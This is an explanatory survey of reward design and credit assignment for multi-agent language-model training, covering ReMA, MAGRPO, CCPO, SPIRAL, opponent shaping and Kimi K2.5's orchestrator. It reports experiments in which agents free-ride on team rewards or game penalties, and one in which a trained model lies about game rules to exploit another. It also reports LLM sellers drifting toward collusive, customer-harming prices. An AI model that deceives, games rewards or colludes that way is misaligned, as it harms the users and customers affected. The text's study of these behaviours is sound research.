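With values of 0.6 and 0.4, the partner has to share at least half the time. An agent trained with a fixed partner that rarely shares will learn not to share either, but two agents that learn together can each make sharing more worthwhile for the other.

*ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, March 2025) splits reasoning between an agent that writes a plan and an agent that follows it. The second agent earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The planner earns the average correctness of the answers sampled from its plan, with a penalty of 1 if it gives away an answer. Training alternates between the agents, updating one while the other stays fixed.

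ReMA beat single-agent reinforcement learning by 1.3 to 3.7 points on three models, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks. Small tests weigh heavily in these averages. With ReMA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 2.85 points higher than it did untrained, but the gain came from two competition tests of 30 and 40 problems, with four more problems solved on each. Its average on the other five benchmarks fell by about 0.7 points.

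*LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest form of team reward. Its method, MAGRPO, adapts GRPO to a team by giving every agent the same advantage, which is the team's reward minus its average over several attempts. Unlike GRPO, it does not divide by the standard deviation. In one experiment, two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B write a program without seeing each other's work. One writes a helper function and the other writes the main function. The reward has four levels, for defining both functions, valid syntax, the share of tests passed, and a main function that uses the helper properly. Each level counts only if the program meets the requirements of the levels below it.

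On problems chosen because they divide naturally into two functions, the trained pair passed 71.2% of tests, up from 40.1% before training. A single 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the same task passed 66.7%. On the HumanEval benchmark, where many problems are too small to divide, the pair passed 61.6% and the single model 65.6%. With another turn and reports of their errors, the pair passed 75.0% on the divisible problems and 68.4% on HumanEval. A summary-writing experiment showed a much larger gain, from 36.7% to 94.5% of the possible reward, but that reward measured text lengths, shared vocabulary and the number of transition words. The comparison models were not trained on this reward, so the gain is weak evidence of which summaries a reader would prefer.

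### What a team reward leaves out

When several agents share one reward, an agent that contributes nothing useful still receives the full reward if its teammates succeed, and training reinforces whatever it wrote. If the writing agent produces a bad report from excellent sources, the agent that found the sources gets the same low score.

These errors partly cancel over many attempts, as they do for the steps of a single agent, but a large team needs a great many. Suppose 100 agents each try to repair one file, each repair succeeds half of the time, and the team's score is the number of files repaired. One agent's success raises the score by exactly 1, but luck among the other 99 typically moves it up or down by about 5. The team needs about 400 attempts before one agent's effect reaches two standard errors.

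A team reward also gives an idle agent little reason to start working. Wan and colleagues saw this in an experiment where the planner could split the problem, rewrite it or pass it on without a plan. A planner with 8 billion parameters learned to vary its choice with the difficulty of the problem. One with 1 billion parameters soon passed everything on, apparently to avoid penalties for bad formatting, and could still earn a reward whenever the other agent solved the problem. MAGRPO's coding pair showed a milder version of this. The main agent often wrote its own backup for what the helper was supposed to do, which protects the team from a bad helper function but also makes a good one less useful. Liu and colleagues tried to keep both agents involved by adding a bonus for using the helper.

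Individual rewards go wrong more easily than a team reward. A checker rewarded for each fault it reports has an incentive to report faults that aren't there, and the writer then wastes time on them. Liu and colleagues chose a team reward because individual rewards need careful design for every role, and badly chosen ones make the agents work against each other. A team reward may be noisy, but it never rewards an agent for something that makes the team's score worse on average. The methods below are meant to keep that property while removing the noise.

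### Three ways to divide a score

In 2001, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer studied the *difference reward*, which asks what the team would have scored without agent $i$:

$$D_i = G(\text{whole team}) - G(\text{team without } i),$$

where $G$ is the team's score. In the example with 100 files, the work of the other 99 agents appears in both terms and cancels. An agent gets 1 if it repaired its file and 0 if it did not, and no longer has to wait 400 attempts to find out.

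Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, replace the agent's action instead of removing the agent. COMA trains a central network $Q$ to predict the team's score from what all the agents do, and compares the action that agent $i$ took with the average over everything it might have done:

$$A_i = Q(a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a')\,Q(a', a_{-i}).$$

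Here $a_i$ is the agent's action, $a_{-i}$ is the other agents' actions, and $\pi_i(a')$ is the probability that the agent chooses $a'$. Suppose an agent searches the web with probability 0.75 and guesses with probability 0.25, and the predicted team score is 0.8 if it searches and 0.4 if it guesses. The weighted average is 0.7, so searching has an advantage of +0.1 and guessing has an advantage of −0.3. This method works well for a game character with a dozen possible moves. An agent that writes a paragraph has far too many possible actions to sum over, and Liu and colleagues add that central networks of this kind scale badly to such large action sets.

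The *Shapley value*, from game theory, lets the agents join the team one at a time in a random order. Each agent gets the change in score when it joins, averaged over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the full team of $n$ agents, $S$ is a possible set of agents that joined before $i$, and $v(S)$ is what that set would score by itself.

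Two small cases show how much the rules differ. In the first, agents A and B must both do their part for the team to score 1. Removing either one drops the score to 0, so each has a difference reward of 1. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the agents can join. Whoever joins second raises the score from 0 to 1, so each gets one half. In the second case, either agent could do the whole job alone. Removing one changes nothing, so both difference rewards are 0. Whoever joins first now raises the score, so the Shapley value is again one half each. Adding an idle agent C doesn't change the credit A and B get.

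| Rule | A and B both needed: A, B, C | Either A or B enough: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Difference reward | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Shapley value | ½, ½, 0 | ½, ½, 0 |

Shapley values and difference rewards both give the idle agent nothing. Shapley values look fairer because they always add up to the team's score, minus whatever an empty team would score. But fairness is not quite what training needs. When two agents do the same work, a designer may want one of them to do something else, yet Shapley values still reward both. The difference reward gives both agents nothing for the duplicated work, and if both respond by stopping, the team fails. Once one agent stops, the other's difference reward rises to 1, so the incentive corrects itself as long as they do not both change at the same moment.

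Neither rule gives much credit for good work when the team fails. If the writer produces a bad report, the score is 0 with or without the good sources, so the agent that found them gets nothing. The sampling in *MALT* handles this case better because it would give the writer the same sources three times. If two of the three reports were good, the sources would be worth 0.67.

### Removing one agent's message: CCPO

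*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the difference reward to a team of two. A Thinker writes out its reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. Removing the Thinker means asking the Solver to answer from the question alone. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the Thinker earns 1 if the Solver is right only with the Thinker's reasoning, 0 if the reasoning makes no difference to the score, and −1 if the Solver is right only without it. Without the Solver there would be no answer to score, so the Solver's reward combines the team's result with the result it gets alone.

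The researchers trained on about 7,500 problems from MATH and tested on MATH-500 and four other mathematics benchmarks. The main baseline was GRPO with a team reward, based on ReMA.

| Model | Untrained team | Team reward | CCPO | CCPO, Thinker removed for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.0% | 60.0% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 46.2% | 51.8% | 53.4% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.4% | 75.4% | 77.6% | 76.0% |
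| Qwen3-4B | 46.4% | 78.0% | 79.4% | Not given |

These are scores on MATH-500. CCPO is ahead for all four models, but by only 1.0 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 11 problems. Each figure comes from a single training run, and on 500 problems a score near 77% has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Across all the benchmarks, CCPO beat the team reward in 13 of 18 comparisons. One of the exceptions was Qwen2.5-7B on AMC23, a small competition test, where it scored 45.0% with CCPO and 57.5% with the team reward. With another training algorithm, GSPO, CCPO raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-1.5B but lowered that of OLMo 3-7B from 87.0% to 84.4%.

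For Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the Solver trained with CCPO did slightly better by itself (last column of the table) than the whole team trained with a team reward. The differences are tiny, but they suggest that CCPO may have helped partly by making the Solver stronger, not only by teaching the Thinker to be useful, since the Solver's reward includes working alone.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the subtraction does much here. The Thinker writes first, so the Solver's chance of success without it depends only on the question. If that chance is 0.5, subtracting 0.5 from every attempt's reward also lowers the group's average by 0.5, which leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Using one fresh Solver-only answer per attempt instead adds noise. If the Thinker is useless and the Solver is right half of the time, the Thinker earns +1 in a quarter of attempts and −1 in another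 quarter by chance. Its reward then has a variance of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the plain team reward.

Li and colleagues prove that if the score without an agent doesn't depend on what that agent did, subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged. The subtraction reduces noise only if that score predicts the team's reward better than a constant 0 would, and GRPO's group average already does. CCPO also reshapes and rescales the difference before using it, so the subtraction alone cannot explain its results. Difference rewards can help more when many agents work side by side, as in the example with 100 files, because the score without one agent then varies between attempts with the luck of the others. Subtracting that score can remove this noise, which a group average leaves in.

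### Comparing each agent with itself

GRPO can also produce misleading advantages when it compares agents that have different jobs. Suppose each agent in a team has its own reward, and a checker with an easy job receives 0.9 or 1.0 while a researcher with a hard one receives 0.1 or 0.2. If the algorithm pools all these rewards, their mean is 0.55 and their standard deviation is 0.40, so the checker's worse attempts get an advantage of +0.87 and the researcher's better ones get −0.87. Training would then reinforce nearly anything the checker does and discourage nearly anything the researcher does.

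Agent-wise normalisation calculates the mean and standard deviation separately for each agent. Both agents' better attempts then get +1 and their worse ones −1. With a team reward, this makes no difference if every agent acts once in every attempt, because all agents then have the same list of rewards. It does make a difference if, say, the team calls the researcher only for hard questions, because the researcher's average reward is then lower than the team's.

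A related problem arises over several turns, because GRPO assumes that all attempts in a group start from the same place, and after one round of conversation they no longer do. The Solver may have a clear plan in one attempt and a misleading one in another. *MAS-OPD* (2026) explains that ordinary GRPO compares these attempts anyway, so it may penalize the Solver for the plan it received. *MALT* avoids this by comparing critiques only with other critiques of the same answer.

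*Stronger-MAS* (2025) introduced AT-GRPO, which groups attempts by agent and by turn. On planning tasks, accuracy rose from 14–47% with a single agent to 96.0–99.5% with AT-GRPO. Gains averaged 9–18% on mathematics and about 4–8% on coding. The planning comparison changes both the number of agents and the grouping, so it does not isolate the effect of grouping. Grouping and normalisation also do not change how credit is divided among agents, so an idle agent in a successful attempt still gets the same team reward as the agent that did the work.

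### What dividing credit costs

A difference reward needs a second score for every agent, which for a team of ten and a group of eight attempts means up to 80 more runs per task, each with one agent missing. Exact Shapley values need a score for every subset of the team, which means 4 scores for two agents, 1,024 for ten, and about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ for a hundred. Anyone using them with more than a few agents has to estimate them from a sample of subsets. *MALT* produces 39 pieces of text per question (3 answers, 9 critiques and 27 refinements), compared with 3 for a single pass through the team.

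CCPO limits the extra computation by removing only the Thinker, but it still has to generate additional Solver answers. Li and colleagues did not give the team reward an equal computing budget, which it could have used for larger groups or more training steps. CCPO's gains are one or two points, small enough that an equal-budget comparison could change which method comes out ahead.

A language model can divide the credit with less computation than running the team again. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey since revised, describes LLM-MCA, in which a frozen language model reads the record of an attempt and assigns each agent a number for each step. The agents don't need this model after training. Li and colleagues tested a variant called SEPO, in which the Thinker and Solver rate themselves and each other. Their ratings can change a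 reward of +1 or −1 by at most 0.2. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, SEPO scored 59.2%, compared with 57.8% for the team reward. With OLMo 3-7B, both scored 87.0%.

The limit of 0.2 offers less protection than it seems to. When every attempt in a group succeeds, a team reward gives no signal. With SEPO, only the ratings then differ between attempts, and dividing by their small standard deviation scales them up to advantages of normal size. On easy problems, the agents would mainly learn to earn good ratings, and they might exploit the rater as they might any other model judge.

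A designer can also avoid the division, either by freezing all agents but one during training or by comparing whole teams with one another.

### When removing an agent gives the wrong answer

If the researcher and the writer both make a serious mistake, removing either one leaves the report bad, so each gets a difference reward of 0 and neither gets any blame. Similarly, when two agents can each do the whole job well, neither gets any credit, because removing either one leaves the result good. Li and colleagues acknowledge that removing one role at a time can give biased credit when agents' contributions interact strongly.

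Information that has already spread causes another error. Suppose the researcher finds a key date, the planner copies it into the plan, and the writer uses the plan. If the researcher's message is deleted but the plan is kept, the date is still there, so the report is just as good and the researcher appears to have contributed nothing. Measuring the researcher's contribution correctly requires rerunning every later step without the researcher, which takes more compute and adds randomness. This is easy in CCPO because there is only one later step. With dozens of agents exchanging messages, nearly everything after the deleted message may need to be rerun.

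Removing an agent can also put its teammates in a situation that never came up in training. A Solver trained only with plans may do badly without one just because the prompt differs from those used in training, which would make even a useless planner appear valuable. Li and colleagues' Solver is partly protected against this because part of its reward depends on its answers without the Thinker.

Researchers have tested few of these methods beyond mathematics, short programs and small teams. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Chenchen Zhang (2026) collected 84 works up to May 2026, including some benchmarks and older background. Twenty-three give the training signal to whole agents, and only two give it to individual messages. The collection includes a method that trains agents with Shapley-based credit, and only one method that estimates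 how the result would have changed without a particular message. Zhang chose the works by hand and warns against reading the counts as shares of the whole field.

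## Rewards for agents whose interests conflict, 2025–2026

A team reward suits agents that work towards the same result. An agent buying a used car for one person and an agent selling it for another work towards different results, so designers give each its own reward. What the agents learn then depends on how the two rewards are related.

In a *zero-sum game*, the rewards always add up to zero, so one agent gains exactly what the other loses. In a *mixed-motive game*, agents can gain by cooperating and also by exploiting each other. The car sale is mixed-motive. If the seller would accept $6,000 and the buyer would pay $10,000, a sale at any price in between gives them $4,000 of gains to share. Each dollar off the price moves a dollar from the seller to the buyer, but if both hold out for too much, there is no sale and neither gains.

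### Self-play in zero-sum games

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, tested whether a model could learn to reason through self-play, which means training by playing against itself. The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (played with just three cards) and a simple negotiation game. The prompt tells the model which side it is playing. At the end of a game, the winning side earns 1 and the losing side −1, or both earn 0 for a draw.

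Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so SPIRAL keeps a separate baseline $b_{g,p}$ for each game $g$ and role $p$. After each game, with reward $R_p$, it updates the baseline and computes the advantage:

$$b_{g,p} \leftarrow 0.95\,b_{g,p} + 0.05\,R_p, \qquad A = R_p - b_{g,p}.$$

Suppose the first player wins 60% of games and loses 30%. Its average reward is +0.3 and the second player's is −0.3. A single baseline for both players would be 0, because their rewards cancel in every game, so neither would learn anything from a draw. With separate baselines, a draw has an advantage of −0.3 for the first player and +0.3 for the second. When the researchers removed the separate baselines, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

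The next table gives average scores on eight reasoning benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before training | Imitation of games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
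| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model to 43.4%, nearly as high as training on all three games together. Liu and colleagues think habits of reasoning carried over from the games. A model judge detected case-by-case analysis in 72% of the game records and 71% of the mathematics solutions from late in training.

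Qwen models can also improve with random rewards, so these gains need a control. When the model trained against an opponent that moved at random, training collapsed, so an arbitrary reward was not enough. But self-play raised the three base models by 8 to 10.5 points and the two models with earlier post-training by only 2.0 and 1.4. Much of what the models learned from the games may therefore be the general habit of reasoning before answering, which they can also learn from ordinary post-training.

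Self-play keeps the difficulty matched to the model's skill. When the model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play, apparently because it had found weaknesses specific to that opponent. In self-play, its win rate against a slightly older version of itself stayed between 50% and 53%, so it always had both wins and losses to learn from.

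A win is among the easiest results to verify, because the rules of the game decide it and nobody has to supply a correct answer. But it measures success only relative to the opponent. A win by bluffing also earns the same reward as a win by careful calculation. Bluffing is legitimate in poker, but the reward does not discourage the model from bluffing when it advises a customer. SPIRAL tested the model on reasoning benchmarks and other games, so the results do not show whether it became less honest elsewhere.

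*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained models on games with hidden roles, where players have to work out who is on which side and influence a vote. Rewarding only the final win or loss did not reliably teach these skills. Adding rewards for reading and influencing other players improved the models. Human judges found the resulting behaviour more persuasive, which helps in a game about votes but can be harmful as well as useful in an assistant.

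### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell of this table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a reward of 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection therefore *dominates* cooperation, meaning that it gives a higher reward whatever the other player does. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each by cooperating.

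Now suppose the designer also pays each agent a share $\alpha$ of the other's payoff. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns $3 + 3\alpha$ and defecting earns $5 + 0\alpha$, so cooperating is better when

$$3 + 3\alpha > 5, \quad\text{or}\quad \alpha > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Against a defector, cooperating earns $0 + 5\alpha$ and defecting earns $1 + \alpha$, so cooperating is better when

$$5\alpha > 1 + \alpha, \quad\text{or}\quad \alpha > \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

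Cooperation dominates once $\alpha$ exceeds 2/3. Between 1/4 and 2/3, an agent does best by doing the opposite of what the other does, so one may cooperate while the other takes advantage of it. The threshold depends on the payoffs. In the version used in *CoopEval* (2026), a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other 2, so cooperation dominates once $\alpha$ exceeds 1/2.

At $\alpha = 1$, each agent's reward is the sum of both payoffs, which is a team reward. This solves the dilemma as long as both agents have it. If one of them meets a defector from elsewhere, it gets a higher reward for being exploited than for defecting. Cooperating gives it a payoff of 0 but a reward of 5, because the reward includes the defector's gain, while defecting would give it a reward of only 2.

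### What training does to cooperative models

Language models tend to cooperate before any training on games where players' interests conflict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated at least as much as a typical human player.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether this survives reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in self-play, using a version of GRPO that rewarded each agent for its own payoff. One game was ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. They left out the game's name and called the actions A and B to keep the models from recalling it. All the models initially earned more than the payoff for mutual defection but drifted towards defection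 during training.

Defection does not dominate when the game is repeated, because players can respond to earlier moves. Against *tit-for-tat*, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, always cooperating scores 30 over ten rounds, while always defecting scores only 14. But an untrained model does not play tit-for-tat. If it often cooperates even after a defection, defecting scores higher, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains players to defect. The algorithm treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment, even though that player is also learning to defect.

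The researchers also designed a conversational game called Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins. Each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. They exchange messages, then both state how many coins they want, and the game scales the demands down if the total exceeds ten. If the players are honest and the one with the winning hand takes everything, they earn an average of 50 each per round. If both always demand all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. Agents trained on their own payoff ended up with this second outcome, telling each other the truth about their hands and then both demanding all the coins.

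Agents learned to lie when lying earned them more reward. Qwen2.5-7B trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, and was exploiting it after about 50 training steps. In some games Qwen2.5-7B claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, accepted the same kind of claim in a single run.

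Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to negotiate prices as a buyer against a language model that played the seller. The buyer first bargained naively, then learned to open with very low offers, reached deadlock for a time, and finally learned to persuade. It captured more of the gains from trade than models over ten times its size. Liu (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller, which learned to set high opening prices and find out which buyers would pay most.

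Each of these agents helps the side that deploys it. In the car sale, a better buyer's agent and a better seller's agent would still divide the same $4,000. A seller's agent can increase that total by finding the buyer who values the car most. But a reward based on the seller's gain doesn't distinguish this from talking a buyer into a higher price.

### Opponent shaping

In *opponent shaping*, an agent's training accounts for how its actions change what the other agents learn. Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 with a method that calculates the effect of an action on the opponent's next learning step. Agents trained with it learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models.

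Piche and colleagues adapted a cheaper method, Advantage Alignment, which only changes the advantage. If $A^1_t$ is agent 1's ordinary advantage in round $t$ and $A^2_t$ is agent 2's, agent 1 trains on

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k.$$

The sum measures how well agent 1 has done in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most. Suppose there was one earlier round, in which agent 2 defected, so agent 1's advantage was −2. The values used for the prisoner's dilemma are $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. If agent 1 now takes an action that gives agent 2 an advantage of −1, the extra term is $0.5 \times 0.9 \times (-1) \times 0.9 \times (-2) = +0.81$, and training reinforces the retaliation. If agent 1's earlier advantage had been +2, the extra term would be −0.81, and training would discourage the same action. An opponent that learns against such an agent does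 better in later rounds if it has treated the agent well, so cooperating becomes more profitable.

Computing the term requires the other agent's advantages, which are available in a simulation where the designer sees every payoff, but the finished agent does not need them. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping (2026)* gives the version for more than two players, with one such term for each other player.

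The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on Trust-and-Split with three kinds of reward signal and paired the results.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed payoffs | Summed payoffs | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed payoffs | Own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
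| Advantage Alignment | Own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed payoffs | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on summed payoffs do almost perfectly with each other and badly against a greedy agent, as the calculation with $\alpha = 1$ suggests. Advantage Alignment agents miss some of the gains from cooperation but are better protected against greedy agents. When the researchers trained a new agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate.

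The method is still fragile. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, which helps explain why the pair averages 41.6 rather than closer to 50. All three runs with another model, OLMo 3 7B, broke down into malformed output. If $\beta$ is too large, agents can raise the extra term by doing badly themselves, since the product of two negative advantages is positive. These agents also take somewhat more than their share from unconditional cooperators (last row of the table). Piche and colleagues cite another project, ShapeLLM, in which language models used opponent shaping to steer opponents into exploitable positions.

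A 2026 successor, *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, extended this kind of training to games in which agents act in a space, and found that agents can earn high rewards without cooperating, or cooperate and still score poorly. Cooperative training helps only if users or developers choose to deploy it, so *CoopEval* leaves six models unchanged and tests changes to the rules of the game that might make cooperation more rewarding.

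### When cooperation means fixing prices

Two competing sellers also face something like a prisoner's dilemma. They both earn more if both keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the other. Cooperation between the sellers harms their customers, who are not players in the game.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used a market in which the quantity that seller $i$ sells at price $p_i$ is

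$$q_i = 100\,\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1},$$

and each unit costs 1 to supply. The formula gives these profits per period:

| Prices of sellers 1 and 2 | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 and 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 67.5 |
| 1.66 and 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.0 | 61.2 |
| 1.66 and 1.66 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 58.5 |
| 1.47 and 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 44.6 |

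A seller rewarded for its own profit gains by undercutting the other until both prices reach about 1.47, the competitive price. A reward for joint profit is highest when both charge about 1.92, the monopoly price. A designer who adds the sellers' payoffs together to stop them undermining each other therefore rewards price-fixing. The summed reward in Trust-and-Split brought agents within 0.1 points of the maximum, so training sellers on joint profit would probably lead them to the monopoly price.

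Sellers may keep prices high even without such a reward. Fish and colleagues prompted two copies of GPT-4, without further training, to maximise their own long-run profit over 300 periods. The prompts did not suggest colluding, and the sellers could communicate only through prices. Prices settled above the competitive level, and under one of the two prompts, profits came close to a monopolist's. The other prompt, which mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, led to lower prices. Inserting a sentence about avoiding price wars into a seller's notes raised its prices, which is good evidence that concern about price wars partly caused the high prices. Other prompted models have behaved similarly when choosing quantities instead of prices, dividing up markets in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) and tending to cooperate in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*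 (2026).

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) used GRPO to train small models as sellers, rewarding each for its own profit. Before training, Qwen3-0.6B charged far more than a monopolist would and earned only 13% of the competitive profit, so its high prices were a mistake, not successful collusion. Self-play brought prices close to the competitive level within 50 training iterations. The lower prices benefited customers, although the same selfish reward had ruined cooperation in Trust-and-Split.

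The model learned to keep prices high when trained against a scripted rival that copied its last price, and to match price cuts when trained against one that kept undercutting it. Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about 2.00 and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit.

Economists usually distinguish a cartel from other causes of high prices by whether the sellers punish a member that undercuts. To test this, the researchers copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compared the other seller's behavior in the two versions. In the first pair of sellers, the other seller did not react, and the cut was profitable. In the second, it matched the cut in full, and the cut lost money. Prices alone would not have distinguished the two pairs. The punishment was weak, since cuts of up to 5% were still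 profitable, and it appeared in only four of nine training runs. The experiment also used small models with scripted partners, so it shows that rewarding an agent for its own profit can teach it to punish price cuts, but not how often this would happen.

The evidence is less clear on how far newer models collude when only prompted. Fish and colleagues report that their findings hold for GPT-5.2. Tran and Yu ran a shorter test of the same model, in which only two of eight sessions reached cartel-like prices and the average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Some prices were still falling when the sessions ended, so the test's shorter length may partly explain why the results differ.

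### Whose welfare the reward counts

All these rewards can be written as a weighted sum of people's payoffs,

$$R_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,u_j,$$

where $u_j$ is the payoff of person or firm $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is how much it counts in agent $i$'s reward. An individual reward gives the agent's own user a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. The prisoner's dilemma with sharing gives the other player a weight of $\alpha$, and a team reward gives it 1. Advantage Alignment includes the other agent's payoff in its training signal, but as a means of influencing that agent and not because its welfare counts. In the pricing experiments, customers have a weight of 0 whether the reward is individual or joint.

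Giving customers some weight would change what the sellers learn, and the amount matters. In the market above, a rise from 1.47 to 1.92 increases joint profit by 22.9 per period. The standard measure of customers' gains, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they paid, falls by 38.8. If the reward gives sellers a weight of 1 and customers a weight of $w$, the higher price scores better whenever

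$$22.9 > 38.8\,w, \quad\text{or}\quad w < 0.59.$$

A designer who gives customers half as much weight as sellers would therefore still reward the higher of these two prices, but one who weights them equally would not.

A verifier can compute the profits, and with a good model of demand it can estimate what customers lost. It cannot work out $w$ from the sales records, because $w$ is a judgment about how much a customer's loss should count against a seller's gain, and two designers who agree on every figure can still disagree about that. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tunes models on explicitly stated preferences and then tests them as competing sellers. In most rewards the choice is implicit, because people are left out of the calculation. In this market, the higher price cuts sales from about 94 units to 73, and the profit figures leave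 out the customers who no longer buy.

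## Training a model to direct sub-agents: Kimi's Agent Swarm, 2026

When several agents work for one user, designers still have to divide the credit for a shared result, though they don't have to balance different people's interests. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 model, released on 27 January 2026, has a mode called Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator divides a task, creates sub-agents to do the parts, and combines their results. Moonshot avoided most of the credit problem by training only the orchestrator. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains how it did this with reinforcement learning.

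The teams in *MALT* and CCPO had fixed roles, such as a generator and a critic, whereas an orchestrator decides during the task how many sub-agents it needs and what each should do. *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, treats this as a key difference between a swarm and a predefined workflow.

### How the orchestrator delegates

Kimi K2.5's orchestrator has two special tools. One creates a sub-agent from a name and standing instructions, and the other sends a task to a sub-agent by name. The orchestrator can launch many sub-agents at once. Each sub-agent is also based on K2.5. It searches and browses with its own working memory and returns a single message when it finishes.

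Having each sub-agent report back in a single message keeps the orchestrator's context small. If 30 sub-agents each read 100,000 tokens, they read 3 million in total, about twelve times K2.5's 256,000-token context. If each reports back in 1,000 tokens, the orchestrator reads only 30,000. But it receives each conclusion without the search that led to it, so it may not notice a sub-agent's mistake.

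In Moonshot's main demonstration, a user supplied 24 hours of video from the game *Black Myth: Wukong*, split into 32 files, and asked for a web page with a timeline. The orchestrator gave each file to its own sub-agent, created nine more to cut short clips, and assembled the page. In its written reasoning, it cited an instruction file that called for parallel sub-agents on large videos, so the example shows that the model can coordinate 32 sub-agents, but not that it would have created them without that instruction.

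### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot's method, parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL), trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on fixed checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. The update masks the sub-agents' messages, as it does other tool results. To save computation, Moonshot started with small sub-agents and later switched to larger ones.

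*Kimi K2.5* gives two reasons for freezing the sub-agents. First, frozen sub-agents need no reward, so Moonshot avoids the credit-assignment errors that would come from judging their work by a team reward. Second, freezing them makes training more stable. If the sub-agents were learning too, the same instruction could produce different work after every update, and the orchestrator would have to keep adjusting.

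Even when the sub-agents are frozen, the orchestrator's reward still depends partly on their luck. Suppose a good plan needs ten sub-agents to succeed, and each succeeds 90% of the time. The plan works in only $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of attempts, so the orchestrator needs many attempts to learn that this plan is better than one that works in 25%. The orchestrator's own steps also still share one advantage, so when the final answer is right, training reinforces its useless assignments along with its useful ones.

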